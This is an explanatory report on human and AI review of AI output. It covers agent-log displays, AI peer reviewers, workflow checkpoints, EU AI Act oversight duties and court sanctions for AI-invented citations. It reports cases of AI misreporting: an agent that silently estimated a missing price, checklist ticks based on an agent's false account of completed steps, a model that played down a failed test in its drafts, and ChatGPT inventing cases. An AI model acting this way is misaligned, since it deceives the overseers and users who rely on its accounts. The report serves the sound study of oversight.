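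In Utah's earlier pilot, Doctronic's AI renews existing prescriptions for 192 drugs. According to Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, doctors review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* describes the first stage as 250 renewals in each drug class, followed by a random sample of about 10%. Counting each class separately is safer, because accuracy with blood pressure drugs is weak evidence of accuracy with antidepressants.

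Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the pilot's first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first doctor asked for more information instead, a second doctor reviewed the case. Between them, the doctors approved 97% of the AI's renewal recommendations.

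If the second doctors were right, the first doctors needlessly delayed about 6% of the sound renewals, while only 3% of the AI's recommendations were unsound. Under the review rule, checking every renewal would then be worthwhile only if an unsound renewal did more than about twice as much harm as a needless delay, even before counting the doctors' time. Unsound renewals probably are that harmful for many drugs. The 3% may also be too low, because the sample was small and nobody rechecked the renewals that the first doctors approved.

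*From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) proposes a five-level scale for such changes, from an AI that only supplies information (A0) to one that manages care and adapts by itself (A4). Once doctors stop approving prescriptions in advance, Nolla's pilot moves from A2, where a person confirms each action, to A3, where the AI acts within limits. Liu and Liu also recommend that organisations withdraw this freedom when the conditions that justified it no longer hold, for example after a change to the model. A small weekly sample may be slow to reveal that those conditions have changed, just as a short set of practice questions can miss a chatbot's errors.

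## Tools that help people find errors

A reviewer who is given an output that contains a mistake may still miss it, especially if the output is long. Suppose the letting agency asks an AI agent, a language model that can open files and search the web by itself, to work out how much of a deposit to return. The agent writes a 12-page report that deducts £400 for a stained carpet. To catch an error, the reviewer needs to see the claim (the tenant owes £400), the evidence (an invoice and two photographs) and the assumption that connects them (the carpet was clean when the tenant moved in). Because the report is long, she also needs to know where to look first.

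The report may also leave something out, such as an older photograph that already shows the stain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that in aviation and monitoring work, people both follow wrong advice from automated systems and overlook problems that the systems fail to flag.

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, treats checking as a search. If it takes κ minutes on average to find an error, the chance of finding it within V minutes is:

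1 − e^(−V/κ)

Let q be the chance that a draft contains an error, c the minutes lost if the error gets through and R the minutes needed to fix it. To lose the least time overall, a reviewer should check for:

V = κ × ln(q / q₀), where q₀ = κ / (c − R)

For any q above q₀, the share of drafts that go out with an error is then q₀. In Lijo's example, κ is 5, c is 600 and R is 10. If 10% of drafts contain an error, the reviewer checks each draft for about 12 minutes, and 0.85% go out with an error. A tool that halved κ would cut her checking time to about 8 minutes per draft and halve the errors that get through.

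The tool might also make her trust the drafts too much. If she thinks errors are ten times rarer than they are, she will check for only about two minutes, and 4.2% of drafts will go out with an error, five times as many as without the tool. In this model, a tool reduces missed errors only if it makes errors easier to find by a larger factor than it inflates the reviewer's trust.

### Displays for checking an agent's work

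*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. The agent keeps a log of its plan, actions and reasons, with screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and used the ordinary log to check them. The final result was wrong in 1 of 9 completed attempts to order a pizza, 5 of 10 attempts to list a website's tuna appetisers and 10 of 12 attempts to compare the prices of aquarium passes and daily tickets. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them worked out the right answer. Participants found the log long and repetitive, and many looked at it closely only if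 the final answer seemed odd.

The second study tested three shorter displays on finished tasks.

| Display | What it showed | Wrong results recognised | Right results accepted | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The agent's main steps | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | A short justification linked to screenshots | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | A checklist of requirements and a list of assumptions | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

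Each display came with different tasks, which may explain some of these differences. People who accepted a wrong result often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart can show that the agent looked up a ticket price without showing that it found the wrong one. The list of assumptions was popular because it showed choices the agent had made without asking.

For the third study, the researchers added the checklist and assumptions to the full log and linked each item to the relevant text and screenshot. Each participant judged four results with this display and four with the ordinary log. Half of the results were wrong.

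| Measure | Ordinary log | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 (72.9%) | 37 of 48 (77.1%) |
| Wrong results caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right results accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time to catch a wrong result | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong result (out of 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

(The counts follow from the published averages.)

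People caught the same number of wrong results with both displays. They caught them faster with the new display, though with 12 people this could be chance. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the result was right, a difference just large enough that chance is unlikely to explain it.

The checklist may have caused the extra confidence. Its green ticks were based on the agent's account of its work, so a step the agent wrongly recorded as complete still got a tick. One participant said of the system, "It just seems like it's 100% confident". Participants could also use the web freely, and many did the task themselves, which may have hidden a real difference between the displays.

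A display can also make a log easier to read without making errors easier to notice. *AgentGUI* (2026) describes a test in which eight people looked up information in agents' logs, such as how an agent had spent its time. The test did not measure whether they could tell when a result was wrong.

### Checking a summary against its source

Someone reviewing a summary may find the source too long to reread. Lawyers face this problem with depositions, which are transcripts of witnesses' sworn pretrial testimony and often run to hundreds of pages. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (Farzi, Dietz and Lewis, 2026) describes a prototype that uses a language model to list the key facts in a transcript, with page and line numbers. The prototype then marks each fact as fully present, partly present or missing in the summary, and checks whether each citation supports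 the sentence it follows.

In one example, a summary put the value of a life insurance policy at $10 million. The cited lines mentioned the amount but not life insurance, so the prototype marked the citation as insufficient. The prototype can also compare two summaries, highlighting the facts they share and those that appear in only one.

The list of missing facts is the most useful part for a reviewer, because she cannot notice an omission by reading the summary alone. But if the model fails to detect a fact when it makes the list, the prototype will not report it as missing. Farzi and colleagues have not tested whether lawyers find more errors with the prototype. They cite an earlier study in which highlighting the source text increased legal experts' trust and reduced their editing time. These changes are improvements only if the experts still corrected the errors. PaperTrail, the similar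 tool for scientific papers, lowered researchers' trust but did not lead them to change more text.

A tool can also suggest what to check first. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested this with 106 freelancers, who assessed GPT-4's answers to 48 questions about law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. Each question had two options, and GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. Participants researched each question online for about 20 minutes. Half the participants also got a list of points to check, written by GPT-4 and ranked by priority.

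People with the list got 73% of questions right, compared with 74% for people without it. Accepting every GPT-4 answer would have scored 75%. Experts judged that whenever GPT-4 was wrong, at least one suggestion on the list was likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. But participants in both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong. The study tested people on subjects they did not know, and finding the right page helps little if the reader cannot tell what it implies.

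### AI reviewers

A second language model can list possible errors for a person to consider. An early example is CriticGPT, which OpenAI introduced in 2024. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) notes that CriticGPT outperformed individual people, but that people working with it did no better than the model alone.

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) measured how many errors newer systems find. He planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, some by changing statements and others by deleting them. He then gave the papers to several versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini and to two commercial review tools.

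The best system, GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort, caught 71 errors, and the worst, the commercial tool Reviewer3, caught 30. All the systems together caught 93, but running the same model three times found no additional errors. The seven errors that every system missed were all deletions. In one paper, for example, Litvak had removed the statement that the authors had reported all their measures and exclusions. A careful reviewer would ask about this, because without the statement a reader cannot rule out that the authors left out unfavourable results.

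A language model matched comments to the planted errors, and Litvak checked only some of the results. Small differences between systems therefore mean little, but the gap between 71 and 93 is large.

### Why different errors matter more than more reviewers

As with models that agree on a false claim, a second reviewer helps only if it does not miss the same errors as the first. If their misses are unrelated, two reviewers that catch shares a and b of the errors together catch:

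a + b − a × b

In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. In a fresh session, Claude found 37.3% of them. GPT-5.4 found 42.7%, and the two together found 56.7%. They would have found 64% if their misses had been unrelated, and 42.7% if Claude had found nothing that GPT-5.4 missed.

Two Claude reviews found 42.7% of the errors, significantly less than the mixed pair. But a single GPT-5.4 review found as many as the two Claude reviews, so the second model may have helped because it was better at this task rather than because it was different. Two GPT-5.4 reviews did not differ significantly from the mixed pair, finding 52.4% of the errors compared with 56.6% in the 29 pieces where both GPT-5.4 reviews worked. Reviews by a cheaper model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, were no better than Claude's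 own. The mixed pair's 56.7% was also the best result among the mixed pairs that Song tried, the lowest of which was 44.7%.

A person can be a more useful second reviewer than another model, even if the person is less accurate. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) had 416 people judge 3,957 items, such as whether a model was lying or an agent's plan was unsafe. Majority answers from groups of three people were right on 62.5% of items, compared with 65.3% for Claude Sonnet. The correlation between people's errors and models' errors was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between Sonnet's and Gemini's. When people were paired with a model, at least one of the two was right on 78% to 79% of test items, compared with 75% when Sonnet was paired with Gemini. But nobody has a reliable way to tell which of the two is right, and the methods that Shi and colleagues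 tried did slightly worse on average than using the better source alone.

*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports a survey of reviewers and organisers who took part in a trial of AI reviews at the AAAI-26 conference. 46.6% of respondents agreed that the AI review found problems a person would have had difficulty catching, and 49.4% agreed that it missed points a person would probably have caught.

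### What false alarms cost

Someone has to read every comment an AI reviewer makes. The 11 systems Litvak lists made a total of 3,641 comments on the ten papers, about 364 per paper. Many were duplicates, and some may have pointed out real flaws already in the papers. He did not measure how many were false alarms.

In Song's study, about 30% of comments matched a planted error. With the letting agency's figures, the rule for worthwhile reviews gives an average gain of £9.50 from checking a comment. A second AI reviewer is less valuable because it repeats some of the first one's findings. By a rough calculation, only about 15% of the new comments from GPT-5.4 matched an error that Claude had missed, so checking one of these comments gains about £1.25 on average.

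Each of Song's documents contained five planted errors. If ordinary documents contained one and the models raised just as many false alarms, only about 8% of comments would be right. Checking them would cost the agency more than it saved. (Song counted any comment about an unplanted error as a false alarm, so the true share may be higher.)

The models' severity ratings help only a little in deciding which comments to read first. Models other than Claude rated 70% of their correct comments as major or critical, but also 55% of their false alarms. A common false alarm was a claim that a real software feature did not exist, possibly because the reviewing model had not learned about it. A reviewer who believed such a comment would replace something correct with a mistake. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), summarizing earlier research on automation, notes that frequent false alarms can also lead people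 to stop using an aid.

### When people rely on the AI reviewer

People can over-rely on an AI reviewer too. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that people might always defer to an AI assistant that gives them persuasive explanations, which could cancel the benefit of involving them.

Jain and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, tested this with an AI fact-checker. To check sentences from Gemini's answers, it searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. The main comparison used 280 sentences on which the fact-checker had low confidence and was 60.5% accurate. Ten groups, averaging about 72 people, saw different parts of its output or none.

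| What people saw | Accuracy when the AI's verdict was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 86% | Significantly lower than with no help |
| Two opposing arguments with their evidence | No significant change | No significant change |

People over-relied on the fact-checker when they saw its reasoning and verdicts. Seeing only quotations helped them when its verdict was right and did no significant harm when it was wrong, perhaps because the AI could find useful evidence and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. Quotations are one of the few aids that have improved people's judgement without making them generally more cautious or more accepting. They may work less well when the fact-checker is confident and wrong, since the comparison left out sentences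 on which it was confident.

The benefit also disappeared with practice. In a later round, people from the same pool who worked without help were 82.7% accurate on the full set of sentences, up from 75.1%. On the 280 difficult sentences, quotations no longer made a significant difference, and people shown reasoning, verdicts and confidence scores together were less accurate than people given no help.

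Shi and colleagues found signs of the same problem with two other kinds of help. In one, people saw three possible answers with reasons, in random order. In the other, the AI split the question into smaller parts and filled in most of them. On questions the model got wrong, the groups' accuracy fell from about 36% without help to 20.6% and 21.8%. On those it got right, accuracy rose by 7.3 and 11.5 percentage points. Overall accuracy barely changed, but people became less useful for catching the model's mistakes because they made more of the same ones. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons do not prove the help caused the change.

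Showing arguments for both sides may reduce this effect. In another experiment by Recchia and colleagues, 192 people discussed questions with GPT-3.5. Those who first read arguments for both answers did better on questions that the model got wrong. Their overall accuracy was 73%, not significantly higher than the others' 69%, and the model alone scored 75%. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, opposing arguments made no difference.

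A second opinion can also make people too cautious about relying on AI. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) reports three experiments in which people saw an AI recommendation together with a second opinion. The second opinion reduced over-reliance on the AI but increased under-reliance, whether it came from another person or another AI. Letting people decide when to ask for a second opinion avoided that increase in some cases.

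If several people check the same AI review, they may also stop making independent judgements. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a small trial in which four people rated a research paper after checking one AI critique of it. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the paper's original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. A trial with only one paper can't show that the critique caused the agreement, but four similar ratings based on one critique are weaker evidence than four separate reviews.

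An AI reviewer can also rely too much on the AI that wrote the draft. Lijo had a language model review AI-written financial briefs, each with nine figures to check. When the prompt made the drafting model seem ten times more reliable than it was, the reviewing model checked seven fewer figures per brief. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it had the true error rate.

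### Checkpoints in a workflow

Another approach is to pause the work at set points until someone approves it. The letting agency's agent could pause after listing the damage, before it calculates any deductions. The reviewer would then have a short list to compare with the photographs, and could correct an early mistake before it carried over into the rest of the report.

In *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026) tested safeguards in 280 runs of AI-assisted social science. In each run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 proposed a research question, planned an analysis of a real dataset and drafted a paper. The main experiment compared 100 runs in which AI did everything with 100 that had two safeguards. First, fixed code, rather than code written by the model, prepared the data and calculated the results. Second, a person had to approve the research question, the method for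 establishing cause and effect, and publication.

Three experts judged the results and found critical failures in 72% of the runs without safeguards and 16% of those with them. The gap was widest for the least familiar dataset, Chinese population registers from the Qing dynasty, where failures fell from 88% to 16%. Invented references and other fabrications were the main failure in 21 runs without safeguards and three with them.

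Zhu and colleagues counted a run as a successful containment, not a failure, if the person refused to approve a flawed study, so the 16% failure rate does not mean that the other 84% of runs produced sound papers. This is a fair measure of whether bad research gets out, but not of how often the system produces good research. In 35% of the runs with safeguards, the method for establishing cause and effect was not credible, compared with 69% without. At most 65% of the runs with safeguards can therefore have produced a sound paper, compared with at most 28% of those without. The improvement is still large, but smaller than the fall in failures from 72% to 16% suggests.

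The other 80 runs tested the two safeguards separately, with 20 runs in each condition. The table shows the share that failed.

| Data handling | Human checkpoints | No checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed code | 20% | 35% |
| Code written by the AI | 45% | 70% |

Both safeguards seem to have helped, but the evidence is stronger for the fixed code. Across both ways of handling data, 13 of 40 runs failed with checkpoints and 21 of 40 without, a difference that could be due to chance. The counting rule also favours the checkpoints, because a flawed run could count as successfully contained only if a person intervened.

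One run shows how the safeguards can work together. The AI tried to find out whether a rural health insurance scheme in China had reduced inflammation, a sign of poor health, by comparing rural people with urban people. The comparison made sense only if inflammation had followed the same trend in both groups before the scheme began, and a fixed statistical test showed that it had not. The AI played this down in its early drafts, but the test had given the person at the last checkpoint a specific assumption to examine and clear evidence against it, and that person refused to approve the paper.

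Zhu and colleagues did not measure how long people spent at the checkpoints or whether different people would have made the same decisions. A busy reviewer could approve every stage without reading it, in which case the checkpoints would offer no protection.

Automating the checkpoint avoids that problem, but the automated test may itself be unreliable. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) describes software that decides whether a new version of a language model application is ready for release. Two people judged 60 of its test cases without knowing its verdicts. They agreed with each other on 83% of cases, while one agreed with the software on 67% and the other on 63%. For one of them, agreement with the software was no better than chance.

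## Rules that require a person to check

Some laws and professional rules require these safeguards. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets duties on staff training, information about a system's reliability, and human checking. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* weakened the training duty from 27 July 2026 and postponed the others.

The Act calls a company that develops an AI system a provider and an organisation that uses one a deployer. A letting agency in the EU whose staff worked with a chatbot would be a deployer, but a tenant who asked the chatbot about her own lease would have no duties under the Act. Three of the four articles in the table apply only to high-risk systems, which are either intended for uses the Act lists, such as ranking job applicants or assessing creditworthiness, or are safety components of certain regulated products, such as medical devices.

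| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Providers and deployers of any AI system | Support for staff's AI literacy | Since February 2025, in its weaker form since July 2026 |
| 13 | Providers of high-risk systems | Instructions that state accuracy and limits | From 2 December 2027 (listed uses) or 2 August 2028 (products) |
| 14 | Providers of high-risk systems | A design that lets people oversee the system | As for Article 13 |
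| 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems | Competent people to do the overseeing | As for Article 13 |

In December 2026, only Article 4 applies. The EU postponed the other three because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Systems already on the market when the new dates arrive are exempt until their design changes significantly. However, systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030.

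### Training, information and oversight

Article 4 originally required providers and deployers to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. Providers and deployers must now "take measures to support" AI literacy, but they don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. The EU made the change partly because the stricter duty burdened small companies. An employer could probably comply by giving a short lesson like the one for Estonian students, which did not significantly reduce their use of wrong answers.

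Under Article 13 of the EU AI Act, the provider's instructions for a high-risk system must state how accurate the system was in tests, what circumstances could change that accuracy and how people should oversee the system. If it did worse on handwritten documents, for example, the provider would have to mention this in the instructions, which could help overseers decide which output to doubt. However, the instructions go to the deployer, so the people affected by a decision may never see them.

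Article 14 requires a system to be designed so that its overseers can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. It also names automation bias and requires the provider to enable overseers to "remain aware" that they may rely on the system too much. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* examines the legal implications of this duty. Awareness alone is a weak safeguard, since doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on using AI critically still did worse when its advice contained errors.

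The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, unless the law exempts a use in policing, migration, border control or asylum on the grounds that this check would be disproportionate. If each person caught 70% of false matches and their misses were unrelated, together they would catch 91%. They would catch fewer if the second person trusted the first. The Act has no similar rule for language models.

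Under Article 26, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system, suspend its use if it may be dangerous, report serious incidents and keep its automatic logs for at least six months.

### Which uses of language models are high-risk

Whether a language model is high-risk depends on what its provider intends it for. The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes*, for example, classifies a system as high-risk if it drafts judgments, or if it analyses the facts of a case and suggests to a judge which precedents apply. Software that transcribes hearings is not high-risk, and neither is a chatbot that explains deadlines on a court's website.

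The Commission also exempts a tool that compares a judge's finished draft with the case file and lists factual questions the draft missed. The exemption covers tools that improve work a person has already completed. Completing the work first makes over-reliance less likely, but experiments with AI reviewers suggest that it can still happen.

A company cannot avoid high-risk status for its AI system by adding a human reviewer, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's summary of the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026). The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the AI Act means.

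The court-related uses on the Act's list involve helping judges or resolving disputes outside court. A tool that helps a lawyer write a brief therefore seems to fall outside the list, and Article 14 would not require anyone to check the brief. The lawyer still has to check it under the rules of the courts and the legal profession.

### Courts and invented citations

Lawyers had a duty to verify their filings long before chatbots existed. In US federal courts, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that its legal arguments rest on a reasonable inquiry. Checking that a cited case exists is also much easier than most of the checks in the experiments, so courts are a favourable setting for a duty to check.

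In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the plaintiff's lawyers used ChatGPT to research an injury claim against an airline, and their filing cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the court and the airline's lawyers questioned the citations, the plaintiff's lawyers stood by them and submitted copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also invented. The judge fined two lawyers and their firm a total of $5,000. He also made them write to their client and to each judge falsely named as the author of an invented opinion. According to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, the judge imposed the sanctions partly because the lawyers had "doubled down" instead of promptly correcting the record.

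Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. It also includes a few cases in which nobody confirmed the use of AI. The legal software company Vaquill reports that the database listed 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them in the United States. Earlier counts come from the database itself, The Volokh Conspiracy's *"AI Hallucination Cases," from Courts All Over the World* (2025) and eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They're Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025).

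| Date | Cases listed | Average added per day since the previous count |
|---|---|---|
| 18 May 2025 | 87 | – |
| 9 June 2025 | 149 | 2.8 |
| 16 December 2025 | 690 | 2.8 |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 | 5.0 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | 5.0 |

A separate British list, kept by the barrister Matthew Lee, has also grown, from 76 cases on 3 September (*76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations*, 2026) to 100 by 28 October (*100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*). Lee's list includes suspected cases, so it is not directly comparable with Charlotin's.

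### What a rising count shows

The number of recorded cases depends on how many people use AI as well as on how carefully they check:

recorded cases = F × h × (1 − v) × s

F is the number of filings written with AI, and h is the share of drafts that contain an invented citation. Someone corrects a share v of those drafts before filing. Courts notice a share s of the rest and mention them in decisions.

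Suppose people write 10,000 filings with AI in one year, 10% of the drafts contain an invented citation, people correct 80% of those drafts, and courts notice half of the rest. That produces 100 recorded cases. If people write 40,000 such filings the next year and correct 90% of the bad drafts, the number of recorded cases doubles to 200, even though the share of bad drafts that people miss has fallen from 20% to 10%.

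A rising count therefore cannot show whether lawyers are becoming more or less careful, though it does show that the fines since 2023 have not stopped people from filing invented citations. The true number is higher than the count, because courts miss some invented citations and, as The Volokh Conspiracy points out, many decisions by US state trial courts are not in searchable databases.

New cases have appeared at about five a day since December 2025, with little change between the first and second halves of that period. This steady pace is equally hard to interpret. Better checking may have offset growing use, or courts and Charlotin may have been able to process only so many cases. eDiscovery Today doubts that better detection explains the earlier rise, because a more thorough search should also have found more cases from 2023 and 2024. But judges and opposing lawyers may have become more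 suspicious of new filings without rereading old ones.

The database also includes people who represent themselves and have no professional duty to verify citations. To measure how well lawyers check, researchers could look up every citation in a random sample of lawyers' filings each year and see whether the share of filings with invented citations falls.

### What courts do about it

Sanctions vary widely:

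- A New York federal judge imposed sanctions that ended the case, then ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his use of AI (Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*).
- A federal judge in Massachusetts barred a lawyer from representing his clients in the case and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 in legal costs (Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*).
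- A Florida appeals court found at least 46 hallucinations in a lawyer's filings, fined him and referred him to the bar (Law360's *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use*).

A fine alone may not make checking worthwhile. If an unchecked brief has a 1% chance of leading to a $5,000 fine, the expected fine is $50, which is less than many lawyers charge for half an hour. The risk of losing the case, the client or a licence is a stronger incentive.

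Courts are also making the duty more explicit. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes a change to one US state's court rules that requires filers to verify that legal authorities "exist and are accurately cited". The output of specialised legal research tools still needs this check. The library cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues that put these tools' hallucination rates at 17% to 33%.

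Checking that a citation is accurate is harder than checking that the case exists, because someone has to read the decision. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who attributed invented quotations to real cases, an error that looking up the case names would not have exposed. When someone pointed it out, he deleted the quotation marks but did not correct what he had written about the cases. He chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and neither the firm's AI policy nor the training it had given over 200 staff prevented the mistake. The court fined him $2,500 but did not sanction the firm.

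### Green's objection to oversight rules

Ben Green examined 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argued that they assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, although the evidence suggests that people cannot. As a result, the policies make faulty algorithms seem safe enough to adopt, and they let agencies and vendors shift the blame for mistakes to the person who was supposed to catch them.

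A rule that requires a person to check AI output can let an organisation blame that person for errors she had little time to catch. For example, a letting agency's reviewer might correct 50 of its chatbot's 100 wrong answers a month and approve the other 50. If a tenant loses money because of one of those 50, the agency can blame her, even if it gave her only 20 seconds to read each answer.

A Delaware federal magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules over a brief with citations invented by AI. One was local counsel, who said he had received the filing at the last minute but accepted responsibility. The judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on only the other two, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. An employer looking for someone to blame might ignore how little time a reviewer had, which a court can take into account.

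Most invented citations are weak evidence for Green's claim about people's ability to spot errors, though. Lawyers can look up a case, and those who file invented ones usually have not. These filings show that people may not check even when they have a duty to, which is a different problem from being unable to spot an error. Green was also writing about government algorithms before ChatGPT existed, and people's ability to catch a language model's errors varies greatly with the task.

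### The case for a named reviewer

Supporters of oversight rules can reply that a reviewer is useful even if she misses many errors. A court can fine a lawyer but not a chatbot, and it can order the lawyer to correct the record and tell the client. If an AI system wrongly rejects a job applicant, the applicant needs someone who can review the application and reverse the decision.

Oversight also has purposes other than catching individual errors. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* cites the OECD's AI Principles, which present oversight as a way to address misuse and unintended uses. For example, a manager could notice that staff were using a general chatbot to rank job applicants, even if the manager couldn't tell which rankings were wrong.

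The AI Act also addresses part of Green's concern about blame by requiring providers to make effective oversight possible and deployers to give overseers authority and support. An agency that gave its reviewer 20 seconds per case would have a weaker defence under these requirements than under a rule that only required a person to approve each decision.

Green accepts some forms of human review. He proposes that an agency first justify using the algorithm and provide evidence that its planned oversight works, then submit both for public review and approval. The main disagreement is therefore about whether an organisation should have to show, before it relies on reviewers, that they can catch errors. Naming a reviewer makes it clear who must answer for a decision, but holding her responsible is fair only if she had a reasonable chance of getting it right.

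### Making the duty testable

Four kinds of evidence would help show whether a reviewer had that chance. The AI Act requires some of them.

| Evidence | What it would show | What the AI Act requires |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate and false-override rate | Whether she can tell wrong output from right | Effective oversight, but no measured rates |
| Time per case | Whether she has time to check | Necessary support, but no minimum time |
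| Authority to override | Whether she can act on an error she finds | Yes |
| Recorded outcomes | Which decisions later proved wrong | System logs and reports of serious incidents, but no general record of whether reviewers were right |

An employer could measure a reviewer's catch rate by planting errors in the work and counting how many she corrects. The same test should measure how often she changes correct output. The test has to be fairly large, because if she catches 15 of 20 planted errors, her true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 51% to 91%.

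The number of overrides is easier to collect but much less informative. If a reviewer overrides none of 1,000 answers, either the AI made no mistakes or she missed them all. Recorded outcomes can help distinguish these cases if somebody finds out which answers were wrong.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that it is still hard to define when oversight is "effective" or when an overseer recognises automation bias. Many organisations do not yet measure how effective their oversight is. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, teams asked for evidence of human oversight often point to an organisational chart, which can show who is responsible but not whether that person catches errors.

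Technical standards could fill the gap, since the Act presumes that a high-risk system complies if it meets the EU's harmonised standards. But the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that only one had appeared, on quality management for AI providers. The Commission still has to issue its guidelines on the requirements for high-risk systems. Spain's AI agency, AESIA, has a guideline on Article 14, but it refers to the 2024 version of the Act and lacks the legal effect of a harmonised standard.

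Utah's prescription pilot comes closer to recording outcomes, since the company reports them to the state every month. But reports of patients' outcomes do not measure how many of the AI's errors the doctors catch. A standard that required a minimum catch rate would also have to specify how testers choose which errors to plant, because an employer could otherwise pass by using obvious ones.
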